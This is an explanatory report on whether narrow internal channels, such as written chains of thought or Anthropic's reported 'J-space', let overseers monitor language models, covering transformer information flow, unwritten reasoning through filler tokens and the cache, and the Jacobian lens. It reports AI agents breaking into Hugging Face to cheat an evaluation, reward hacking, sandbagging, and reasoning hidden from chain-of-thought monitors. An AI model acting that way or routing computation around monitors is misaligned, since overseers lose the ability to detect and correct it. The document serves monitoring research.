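# Could a narrow internal bottleneck make advanced AI models easier to monitor?

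## What a bottleneck is and what a monitor needs from one

In a language model, a bottleneck is a channel of limited capacity through which information must pass, or usually does, between parts of the computation. People who work on AI safety are interested in bottlenecks because companies now run language models as agents that browse the internet, write and run code, and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and these agents sometimes do things nobody asked for. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), a post by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, describes the break-in as reconnaissance by agents looking for ways to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

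Someone overseeing such agents can wait for the harmful action, which may be too late, or inspect the many millions of numbers inside the model, few of which anyone knows how to interpret. If the computation that matters had to go through one small channel, or bottleneck, and people could read what was in it, the overseer could watch only that channel. It is an open question whether any real model has such a channel, and the answer depends on how the models are built.

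### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. Given the prompt "What is 17 times 24?", a transformer first splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. This prompt might become six tokens: "What", "is", "17", "times", "24" and the question mark. At each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, explains that this vector initially encodes little more than the identity of its own token. At that stage, the vector at the fifth position represents "24" and holds nothing about multiplication.

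The vector then goes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer reads the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Part of a layer works on each position separately. The other part, attention, moves information between positions, and only from earlier ones to later ones. Each position has a query, a key and a value. Attention compares a position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value is added to the vector. In the example, attention at the question mark can bring in "17", "times" and "24", which later layers can then use to do the multiplication. After the last layer, a fixed matrix (the unembedding) turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks one token using those scores. One run through all the layers is called a forward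 pass, and it produces one token.

If a model asked for 17 times 24 answers at once, its next token has to be "408", and it has to do the whole multiplication in a single forward pass. The model can also write its working first: 17 times 20 is 340, 17 times 4 is 68, so the total is 408. This kind of text is called a chain of thought, or CoT. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to a scratchpad. Each new token is added to the end of the sequence and enters the next forward pass as input at the bottom. By the time the model has to produce "408", its input already contains "340" and "68", so it only has to add them.

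Along with the new token, each pass of the model passes on the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values that every layer computed at every earlier position so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The cache holds far more than the text does. But an entry from layer 30 is available only to layer 30 at later positions, so cached information can move forward along the sequence and up the stack, never back down. Only the written token carries a result from the top of the stack to the bottom, where a complete new pass can work on it. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can hold therefore has to go through the text at some point, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) bases its case for reading the chain of thought on this fact.

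### What a monitor sees

A monitor is anything that watches a model at work and raises an alarm. Korbak and colleagues describe a chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor as an automated system that reads the model's chain of thought along with other relevant information and flags what looks suspicious, so that developers can block the response, substitute a safer action or investigate further. The monitor is now commonly a language model itself, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, part of their work for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

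Such a monitor may look at the model's actions (its outputs and tool use) or the text of its reasoning. It may also look at activations, the numbers computed inside a forward pass. Developers usually monitor activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise one pattern. Goodfire built probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Developers can also combine these sources. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and finally human responders.

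Suppose the model in the example answers 409. A monitor that sees only the answer cannot tell whether the error was accidental or deliberate. One that also reads the working might find that the model calculated 17 times 4 as 69, or a remark about giving the user a wrong figure.

Monitorability measures this difference. The definition in general use comes from a 2025 OpenAI paper by Guan and colleagues. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives it as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". A model's monitorability therefore depends on who is monitoring, what they can see and which property they are trying to predict. That property may be an outcome (whether the model cheated on a coding task), a process (whether it used a certain theorem) or an influence (why it behaved as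 it did). Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, is a case of influence, because the wrong answers do no harm in themselves and the worry is why the model gave them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more loosely, for how far people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

### Why a small channel is not enough

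A bottleneck is attractive partly because it gives a monitor less to read and leaves a model fewer places where a harmful plan could go unseen. Narrowness alone provides neither benefit, as two variations on the multiplication example show.

Suppose engineers replace a model's written reasoning with a code, so that each forward pass can hand the next only a single number from 0 to 131,071. There are 2^17 such numbers, so the channel carries at most 17 bits per step, the same as one token from a vocabulary of that size. Asked for 17 times 24, the model outputs 51,906, then 7,733, then the answer. Training gave those numbers whatever meanings helped the next pass, and a monitor who doesn't know the meanings learns nothing from seeing the numbers.

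A model could also write out the long multiplication in perfect English when it had already arrived at 408 in its first forward pass, before writing any of the working. Anyone can read this channel, but the answer never depended on it. If the model had arrived at 408 for some quite different reason, the working might have looked just the same.

A useful channel therefore needs coverage and legibility. Coverage is the share of the safety-relevant computation that has to pass through the channel, and the optional working has too little of it. Legibility is how well a person or another model can understand what is in the channel, which is where the numerical code fails. A channel also needs durability, because a monitor that depends on it will stop working, possibly without anyone noticing, if further training, larger scale or new architectures erode its coverage or legibility.

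### Coverage and bypass

A bypass is computation that affects behaviour without passing through the monitored channel. Some bypasses are harmless. When Anthropic prevented its model Claude from using the J-space, a small set of internal representations linked to words, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. Grammar and the recall of simple facts evidently bypass the J-space, which would concern few overseers. They would be more concerned if a model's motives bypassed the channel they monitor. Korbak and colleagues concede that, even on a hard task, a chain of thought might contain only benign-looking reasoning while the incriminating reasoning stays in the activations.

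Even if a model must write to reach an answer, its writing may not show everything that influenced the answer. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model diagnosing a patient, which needs written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units. Once it has converted them, the patient's age can affect the diagnosis within a single forward pass, leaving no trace in the text for a monitor to find.

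Bürger and colleagues also found the effect in practice. They took correct diagnoses that the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving without a chain of thought, and compared how often it gave them with and without a given attribute in the patient's record. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of these answers, but this influence almost never appeared in the reasoning. Such a bias is very different from a plot, and the tasks were benign stand-ins for misbehaviour. Bürger and colleagues expect the text to become monitorable once a property takes many consecutive forward passes to work out, which a long covert plan might require but a passing bias does not. How much dangerous behaviour needs that much reasoning is still disputed. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, accepts in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that reading the chain of thought will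 miss harms that require no complex reasoning.

The word "coverage" also has a narrower use. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, apply it to a text that contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output. That is something one can grade by reading, on their scale from 0 to 4. But the optional working in the multiplication example would get full marks, because every step is there, although none of it had to be. (They try to avoid such cases by grading only tasks hard enough to require written reasoning.)

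### What makes a channel legible

Emmons and colleagues grade legibility separately from coverage, and their checks show that the two can change independently. When they re-encoded real chains of thought in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, the legibility scores fell sharply. When they deleted important steps instead, coverage fell, but the remaining text often stayed as readable as before. A chain of thought that is unreadable as written may still earn full coverage if an expert who decodes it finds all the steps.

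It is harder to tell whether a new kind of channel is legible at all. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) offers two approaches. One is to test whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the channel's contents alone. The other is to ask what training shaped the channel to do. If training pushed it to imitate human writing, its contents should mean roughly what they appear to mean, though this becomes less likely as training adds other incentives.

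*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) turns the training-history approach into a rule that developers can apply before training a model. A channel counts as an interpretable bottleneck if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, if nobody has since enlarged the set of possible outputs (with vectors, say, or newly invented tokens), and if nobody has altered the model to treat those outputs as a different type of data. The last condition closes a loophole in which a developer takes a model that reasons in vectors and trains it to encode each vector as a string of English words and decode it on the other side. The result would look like text but would be another case of the 17-bit code. The rule deliberately allows ordinary training, so a chain of thought still qualifies even if reinforcement learning (training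 by reward) has made it unreadable in practice. The rule therefore classifies architectures and training recipes, and cannot show that a particular model's reasoning makes sense to a reader.

### Enforced and learned bottlenecks

How long a channel lasts depends a good deal on what keeps information in it. An enforced bottleneck keeps information in the channel because the architecture leaves no other route, while in a learned bottleneck the model came to use the channel during training, though the architecture doesn't require it. Korbak and colleagues draw a similar distinction within written reasoning, between the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. A transformer has to use the text for a long enough calculation, but a capable model may write out the working for 17 times 24 only because training made it likely to. Further training can change that without any change to the architecture.

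The transformer enforces coverage by forcing long reasoning through tokens, but the model learns legibility from pretraining on human text. Nothing in the architecture makes the token "340" mean 340. Coverage can also shrink, because models that manage more within one forward pass need the text for fewer tasks. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties behind monitorability are already weakening, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated. An architecture that let a model feed its vectors back to the bottom of the stack without turning them into words could remove the enforcement altogether.

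Two of the three main candidates for a channel to monitor are written reasoning and the J-space. Written reasoning is the most familiar, and developers already monitor it. As a bottleneck, it is enforced for long chains of steps and learned for shorter ones. The J-space is a learned bottleneck inside the forward pass, which written reasoning does not cover. Its narrowness is an empirical finding. The vectors that define it could together span the whole residual stream, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that only a relatively small number are strongly active at a time.

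The remaining candidate is a bottleneck that developers build in on purpose. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, a forum post, proposes using early exits from the forward pass to shift computation out of the activations and into the chain of thought. Preliminary tests showed a minimal loss of ability. A designer can aim for coverage and legibility from the outset, but the bottleneck will last only while developers accept any loss in performance, and Hashim reports that researchers fear competition will push companies to favor performance instead.

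## How information moves through a transformer

The states inside a transformer form a grid. Each column is a token position, each row is a layer, and each cell holds the residual stream at that position after that layer has added its result. Row 0, at the bottom, holds the token vectors. Someone who monitors only the text knows which tokens went in but sees nothing in the rows above. How much they miss depends on which cells can affect which others without passing through a new token.

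### The dependency graph

The model computes the state at position t and layer l from the state one layer below at the same position and, through attention, from the states in that lower layer at every earlier position. Attention uses the lower layer because, as *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) points out, each layer computes its keys and values from its input rather than its output. The states in the lower layer depend in turn on the layer below them, and so on down to the tokens. So the state at (t, l) can depend on any state (t′, l′) where t′ is no later than t and l′ is lower than l. It cannot depend on other states at layer l or on any state above it, even those the model has already computed at earlier positions.

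Information that passes from one position to another without appearing in the text moves up at least one layer each time. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls results that the model hasn't written out "depth-frozen", because the cache keeps them but lower layers can't use them. The top layer's output doesn't enter the cache at all.

Suppose an 80-layer model is asked whether 17 × 24 − 8 is a perfect square. (It is, because 408 − 8 = 400 = 20².) Say the model has computed 408 by layer 50 and needs 20 layers for each of the two remaining steps. It gets to 400 at layer 70 and would need to reach layer 90 to finish. At the next position, layers 71 to 80 can use the 400, but ten layers are too few for the last step. Layers 1 to 70 don't have access to it and can only redo the work from the question, which again gives 400 at layer 70. If the model writes "400", however,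 the number enters the next position at the first layer, with all 80 layers available to finish the calculation. The layer counts here are invented, but real transformers have the same limit. An unwritten calculation can pass through the stack of layers only once, however many positions it crosses. Opaque serial depth, a measure of the longest calculation a model can do without a readable step, is based on this limit.

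Transformers have this shape because it makes training efficient. No cell depends on a higher cell to its left, so the hardware can compute a whole row at once for every position in a training text. Wang and colleagues observe that the restriction has no benefit when the model is generating text, since it then has to produce one token at a time anyway. Developers didn't adopt the restriction to help with monitoring, and they would have little reason to keep it if they found another way to train efficiently.

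Some current models already depart from the plain grid. Qwen3.6-27B has full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, according to *Minima-KV* (2026). The other 48 are recurrent layers (Gated DeltaNet), which carry a running state from each position to the next. Information in a recurrent layer can therefore move between positions without moving up a layer. This allows longer calculations that the model doesn't write out, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that information still cannot move down to an earlier layer. A forum post, *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026), describes a more serious exception. Some designs for models that loop their layers save memory by letting later loops overwrite the cache entries of earlier ones. An early loop at the next position can then read the result of a late loop, so information passes from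 deep to shallow computation without going through a token.

### Bits per token and bits per activation

A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes 17 bits to store, while a residual stream of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each takes 131,072 bits, about 7,700 times as much. (The match with the vocabulary size is a coincidence.) The cache is larger still. For Llama-3.3-70B, *KV-LTM* (2026) calculates its size as 2 (a key and a value) × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes, or 327,680 bytes per token. The table lists this figure with one for Qwen3.6-27B from *Minima-KV* and two from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025).

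| Stored for one token | Bits | Multiple of 17 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The token itself | 17 | 1 |
| Residual stream at one layer (8,192 numbers) | 131,072 | 7,700 |
| Attention cache, Qwen3.6-27B | 524,288 | 31,000 |
| Cache, DeepSeek-V3 | 562,176 | 33,000 |
| Cache, Llama-3.3-70B | 2,621,440 | 154,000 |
| Cache, Llama-3.1-405B | 4,128,768 | 243,000 |

These are amounts of storage, and the usable information is much smaller. The last binary digits of each number have little effect on later layers, and most combinations of 8,192 numbers never occur. The table also suggests that some of this storage is unnecessary. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama-3.1-405B (671 billion against 405 billion) but stores about a seventh as much per token, because it compresses the keys and values of all its attention heads into one smaller vector.

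The length of the prompt also limits how much information the activations can carry. With the weights fixed, the activations depend only on the tokens, so they can differ only if the tokens do. There are at most 2^102 possible six-token prompts, so the 131,072 bits stored above the question mark in "What is 17 times 24?" can carry at most 102 bits of information in Shannon's sense, where a message carries more information the more alternatives it rules out. A text would need about 7,700 tokens before it could fill one such vector.

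This ceiling is a case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. Activations depend on the user's request only through the text, so they contain no information about the request that isn't in the text.

The text alone does not give a monitor everything it needs. Shannon's measure of information ignores the computation needed to work out what the text implies. The words "17 times 24" determine the answer, so an activation that encodes 408 adds no bits, but reading it saves the monitor a multiplication. A monitor with the text and the weights could rerun the model and recover every activation, up to rounding error, but it would still have to interpret them.

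The theorem limits the return path from the top layer to the bottom. The bottom of a new column depends on the previous top-layer state only through the chosen token, so it can receive at most 17 bits about that state. A thousand tokens of reasoning can carry at most 17,000 bits, and readable English carries far fewer because earlier words make many of the later ones easy to guess. The 17-bit limit doesn't apply to the new column as a whole, because its higher layers can also receive information about the old column through the cache.

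### Does all reasoning have to pass through tokens?

In a transformer, information from high layers can get back to low layers only through the text, but later forward passes can also use information stored in the cache. People often explain the chain of thought by saying that a forward pass computes thousands of numbers and keeps only one token, so all of a model's reasoning has to pass through the text. That explanation overlooks the cache. How much this matters depends on whether trained models actually use the cache to carry results they haven't written.

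Researchers can test whether a model passes calculations through its cache by giving it tokens that carry no information about the question, such as the same row of dots after every question. Any calculation the dots help with must then travel through the cache. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots in 2023, and that in 2024 Pfau and colleagues got small transformers to use them only after specialised training. Greenblatt then found that recent large models benefit without such training. With 300 counting tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts together rose from 18 to 34 per cent.

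Brauer and colleagues studied two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, by putting dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer, without letting the models reason in words. This filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54 to about 72 per cent on sums such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93", and from 31 to 61 per cent on small systems of equations. Kimi K2's accuracy on the equations rose from 18 to 36 per cent. Filler placed before the question had no effect. The dependency graph explains why: a position cannot attend to later ones, so filler that comes before the question cannot be used to process it.

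The attention patterns changed too. Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 gave up to 15.8 per cent of its attention to the question. With filler, this fell to 3 or 4 per cent at the same layer, while 13 to 18 per cent went to the filler, whose positions were attending to the question. Brauer and colleagues then took pairs of Mozart-style questions with the same number to add but a different fact, and copied only the cache entries for the dots from one run into the other. The donor's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the receiving model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases. The low rate is not surprising, since the receiving model still had access to its own question. Because the dots were identical in both runs, the information that changed the ranking had passed between positions without appearing in the text.

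The most useful result for monitoring is the order in which intermediate values appeared. When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations with no filler, the values appeared one after another up the layers of a single column. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order by depth but were spread across the columns. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This comparison was made by eye on a single task, but it fits the graph. Dots give the model more columns to work in, but each column still has only 80 layers, or 61 in DeepSeek's case. Dots should therefore help with calculations that split into parallel parts, and help much less with long chains in which each step depends on the previous one.

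*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and found that the benefit of filler varied by model and task. Counting from 1 to 100 before answering raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46 to 57 per cent on multi-step arithmetic and from 72 to 82 per cent on four-digit multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic. Qwen3-235B gained on neither, though other kinds of filler did help it. GPT-5.5 scored over 98 per cent on both tasks without filler, so it had almost no room to improve. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B a lasting benefit from filler.

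The finding hardest to reconcile with hidden reasoning came from their attention-blocking tests. In one multiplication test, Qwen3-235B kept its accuracy gain even when the filler positions couldn't attend to the question or anything else before them, so the gain didn't come from working on the problem at those positions. A rise in accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of unwritten reasoning, and the cache transplants are much stronger evidence.

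Baherwani and colleagues also gave the models a side task. The system prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" instead of giving the product whenever the product was odd. On those problems it complied 33.5 per cent of the time without filler and 44.5 per cent with it, and was as good at multiplication as before. Filler did not significantly improve compliance with two harder rules. The odd-product rule is easy to apply because the last digits of the two numbers determine whether their product is odd, and nobody was trying to evade a monitor. Still, a reader could not tell from the filler that the model was checking for odd numbers.

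### Do models compute ahead?

Ordinary text has no blank positions that a model could use only to prepare information for later. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes this as a tension, because each state has to predict the next token and also hold the information that later positions will read. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) offered two explanations for why earlier states contain information that is useful at later positions. Under "breadcrumbs", the information that helps with the current token also happens to help later. Under "pre-caching", the model computes information that is useless for the current token because it will help with a later one.

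The test for pre-caching was to train models myopically. Normally, a bad prediction at position 50 makes training adjust the computation at position 10 that position 50 used. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) explains that myopic training cuts this link at the earlier position's keys and values, so training adjusts each position's computation only to improve that position's own prediction. The test showed little pre-caching in GPT-2, a small model, and more in larger models.

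The task matters as well as the size. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's computation before its first output token had in common with its states at later tokens. This overlap faded within a few tokens in models producing strings from a formal grammar, but stayed high and sometimes grew in models solving path-finding problems.

Measures like this can mislead, because a state may contain information that the model doesn't use. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note that a probe could predict the future output of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but that this would not be evidence of planning. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of the future word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. Their simplest test was the sentence "Someone who handles financial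 records is", which calls for "an" because the next word is "accountant". Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, and did worse when Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features that represented the coming noun.

That is looking ahead by one word. On rhyming couplets, the same models often settled on a rhyme early but didn't build the line towards it. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku does build towards the rhyme, choosing "rabbit" before it starts a line and then writing the line to lead to that word.

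Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used couplets to distinguish the information a state contains from the information the model uses. When the first line ends in "fright", a probe can predict the coming rhyme from a large model's state at the line break, and this signal got stronger with size in all three model families they tested. They then replaced the line-break state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the completions switched to the new rhyme (with only five pairs of prompts, the true figure could be between 48 and 78 per cent). This model relied on the line break from about layer 30, and five attention heads were mainly responsible for moving the rhyme information there. The swap had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept attending to the word "fright" itself. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar split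 between Gemma2 9B, which can be steered from the line break, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

A monitor can read the word "fright" when a model looks back at it, but what Gemma-3-27B works out and stores in its cache doesn't appear in the text. On general text, Ma and Rui's probes did no better eight tokens ahead than guessing from word frequencies, so models of this size probably don't routinely plan far ahead without writing the plan down. All of these open models are well behind the current frontier, though, and evidence from several model families indicates that larger models compute ahead more.

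### Narrow in width, narrow in depth

Written text is a narrow channel that carries 17 bits per token. Each token goes through the full stack of layers again, though, so a written calculation has no fixed limit on its number of steps. The cache carries tens of thousands of times more information but is limited in depth, because whatever enters it can only move to higher layers. The residual stream inside a single column is also wide but limited in depth, because it ends at the top layer.

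In a standard transformer, only the sampled token carries information from the top layer back to the bottom. Wang and colleagues added a wider channel by feeding the top-layer vector back into the bottom of the stack along with the token. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) similarly gives shallow layers access to the preceding token's deeper results.

Even a standard transformer can do a calculation without writing it out in text, provided the sequential steps fit within its layers. Such a calculation can be quite large if the model spreads it over many positions. To catch it, a monitor has to look at the activations. The leading candidate for a bottleneck there is the J-space, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports has limited capacity.

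## The J-space, a small set of word-linked representations

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain why people have access to so little of what their brains do. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which run in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. The workspace holds very little at once, so attending to one thing can keep another out. For example, people absorbed in a task may fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed a neural mechanism, in which neurons with long-range connections keep the selected information active and spread it across the cortex.

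If a language model had a workspace like this, a monitor could read it and ignore most of the other activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a candidate in Claude Sonnet 4.5. People can put the contents of the human workspace into words, so the researchers looked for internal representations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. They then tested whether these representations had the other properties of a workspace. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Nobody designed the structure; it emerged during training, according to *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers.

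### The Jacobian lens

Suppose a user asks a model how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Before it can answer 8, the model has to infer that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The residual stream probably represents "spider" somewhere in the middle layers, but that representation is hard to recognise among thousands of numbers. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, identifies a representation by its effect on the model's later output.

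The residual stream at position t and layer l is written h(t, l). If someone changes one of its numbers slightly and runs the rest of the model, the final-layer vector changes at position t and, through attention, at every later position. When the change is small enough, its effect on the final layer is proportional to its size. The Jacobian is the matrix of these proportions, with one entry for each pair of a number at layer l and a number at the final layer. For a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, it has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns.

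Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the model's pretraining data. They averaged them over the sequences, over every starting position t and over every position t′ from t onwards, which gave one matrix for each layer:

J(l) = average of ∂h(t′, final) / ∂h(t, l), for all t′ ≥ t

(In practice they stopped one layer below the top, because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.) The matrix works as a shortcut past the remaining layers. Multiplying an activation h by J(l) gives an estimate of what it contributes at the top, and the model's own unembedding matrix W then turns that into a score for every token:

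lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(l) · h))

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model always applies before the unembedding, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the probabilities produces a ranked list of words. The product W · J(l) has a row for each token in the vocabulary, called a J-lens vector. The vector for "spider" at layer 50 is the direction in that layer's residual stream that, on average, pushes the model most strongly towards saying "spider".

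The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes up what a representation means with how the model uses it in that prompt. On the prompt about legs, strengthening the "spider" representation should make "8" more likely, so this prompt's Jacobian would connect the representation with "8". In a text about gardening, the same representation might make "web" or "bite" more likely. Averaging over 1,000 sequences mostly removes these context-specific effects but keeps the tendency to make the model say "spider" at some point, which is common to many contexts.

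The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer, without the Jacobian. This assumes that "spider" has the same direction at every layer, which is roughly true near the top but not lower down. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), an explainer, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens gave words such as "been" and "not" at first, and "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. Later layers gave "legs" and "claws".

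The tuned lens uses a separate map at each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. It predicts that output so well that it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a question that required identifying the planet Mars to reach the answer "red", it gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the difference in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic asked him to write. A trained map picks up everything that usually accompanies a representation, including conclusions the model computes only in later layers. The J-lens uses a Jacobian, which measures the effect of a change too small to set off those later computations. The J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, but a monitor doesn't need that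 prediction because it will see the token anyway.

The readouts are only a rough guide to what the model represents. The lens has one vector per token, so "blackmail", which takes more than one token, appears as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a variant with vectors for about 12,700 common words, which recovers "blackmail" but sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the concepts are related, and some lists make no sense to a human reader. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, because it only approximates whatever working memory the model has.

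Once someone has computed the matrices for a model, a reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer. Other researchers have quickly adopted the method. Nanda's review draws on a reproduction with Qwen 3.6 27B, and *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) applies the lens to models that may be colluding. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on a much smaller and older model. Nobody yet knows how the structure depends on a model's size or when in training it appears, though it is already there before a model learns to act as an assistant. Hugging Face's *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides lenses for 24 stages in the training of one open model, which should help researchers find out when the structure appears.

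### From the lens to the J-space

The J-lens ranks the whole vocabulary for every activation, so even an activation that has nothing to do with words has a top 25. Gurnee and colleagues therefore had to define the J-space more carefully to find out which words an activation actually contains, and the obvious definition doesn't work.

Defining the J-space as everything that combinations of J-lens vectors can produce would make it include every possible activation, because a vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. With 131,072 tokens and 8,192 dimensions, there are 16 vectors for each dimension, enough to span the entire residual stream. The vectors could also be combined in infinitely many ways to produce each activation, so no single set of words would describe it.

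Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many vectors can be combined. They define the J-space as the set of all sparse, nonnegative combinations of J-lens vectors. Sparse means that only a few vectors contribute, usually no more than 25, and nonnegative means that vectors can be added but not subtracted.

A toy example shows how much this excludes. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, so each activation is a point on a plane, and the vocabulary has three words, each an arrow from the origin in a different direction. Combinations of the arrows can reach any point on the plane. But if each point may use only one arrow, which can be stretched or shrunk but not reversed, the reachable points form three lines running out from the origin. With 25 arrows allowed in thousands of dimensions, the reachable points form 25-dimensional cones, one for each choice of 25 words, and most points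 still lie outside all of them.

In practice, an algorithm searches for the few J-lens vectors that best rebuild an activation. The combination it finds is the activation's J-space component, and the rest is the non-J-space component.

All 8,192 numbers continue to the next layer, so the J-space does not physically narrow the model. The leftover part travels in the same neurons as the J-space component, and later layers can read either. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, regard this as a difference from the brain, where their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with a distinctive shape and location. The only limit is on how many word-linked directions are active at once, and nothing in the architecture enforces it.

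### Which layers it occupies

The J-lens gives meaningful readouts in only some of the model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered each by its percentage depth, from 0 to 100. Up to about layer 38, the readouts are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they concentrate sharply on a few words, and the same words tend to stay near the top of the ranking from one token to the next. In the last few layers, the readouts switch to the token the model is about to produce. In an 80-layer model, the middle range would run from about layer 30 to layer 74.

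These measurements all rely on the J-lens, so the lower boundary could just be the depth at which the lens stops working. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test without the lens. They took 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the input vectors for two countries, varying the proportions from all of one to all of the other. They used 16 pairs of countries. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From around layer 38, it stayed close to its value for one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold.

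Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test of this kind after seeing a draft of the paper. In their theory, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, a transition they call ignition, and they objected that the draft didn't demonstrate it. The new result suggests that something changes at about the right depth, although a closer analysis found that the switch sharpens gradually between layers 21 and 42. The result doesn't rule out that the first third of the model contains concepts in a form the J-lens can't read, and Gurnee and colleagues leave this open. Until someone settles the question, a monitor using the lens effectively can't read those layers.

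Later studies have tended to reuse the band rather than measure it again. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) maps the 38 to 92 per cent range onto another model's layers. Fixing the range in advance protects against picking whichever layers give the best result, but it is no evidence that the other model's workspace lies in that range.

### How much it holds

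Gurnee and colleagues counted the active vectors by rebuilding activations from J-lens vectors, adding more until the next one improved the fit by less than a random direction would. The count was close to zero in the first third of the model. Across the band it levelled off, typically at about 25, with some variation between contexts.

By a rough calculation, the active J-space vectors carry information on the scale of a short written passage. Choosing 25 words from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes about 341 bits, as much as 20 written tokens, and the strengths of the 25 vectors can carry more. The true figure for the choice of words should be much lower, because they tend to come in related groups. The total is still small next to the 131,072 bits needed to store the residual stream. But the model has a separate set of active vectors at every position and layer, and later positions can retrieve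 earlier ones through attention, so monitoring a long task would mean reading a great many short lists of words.

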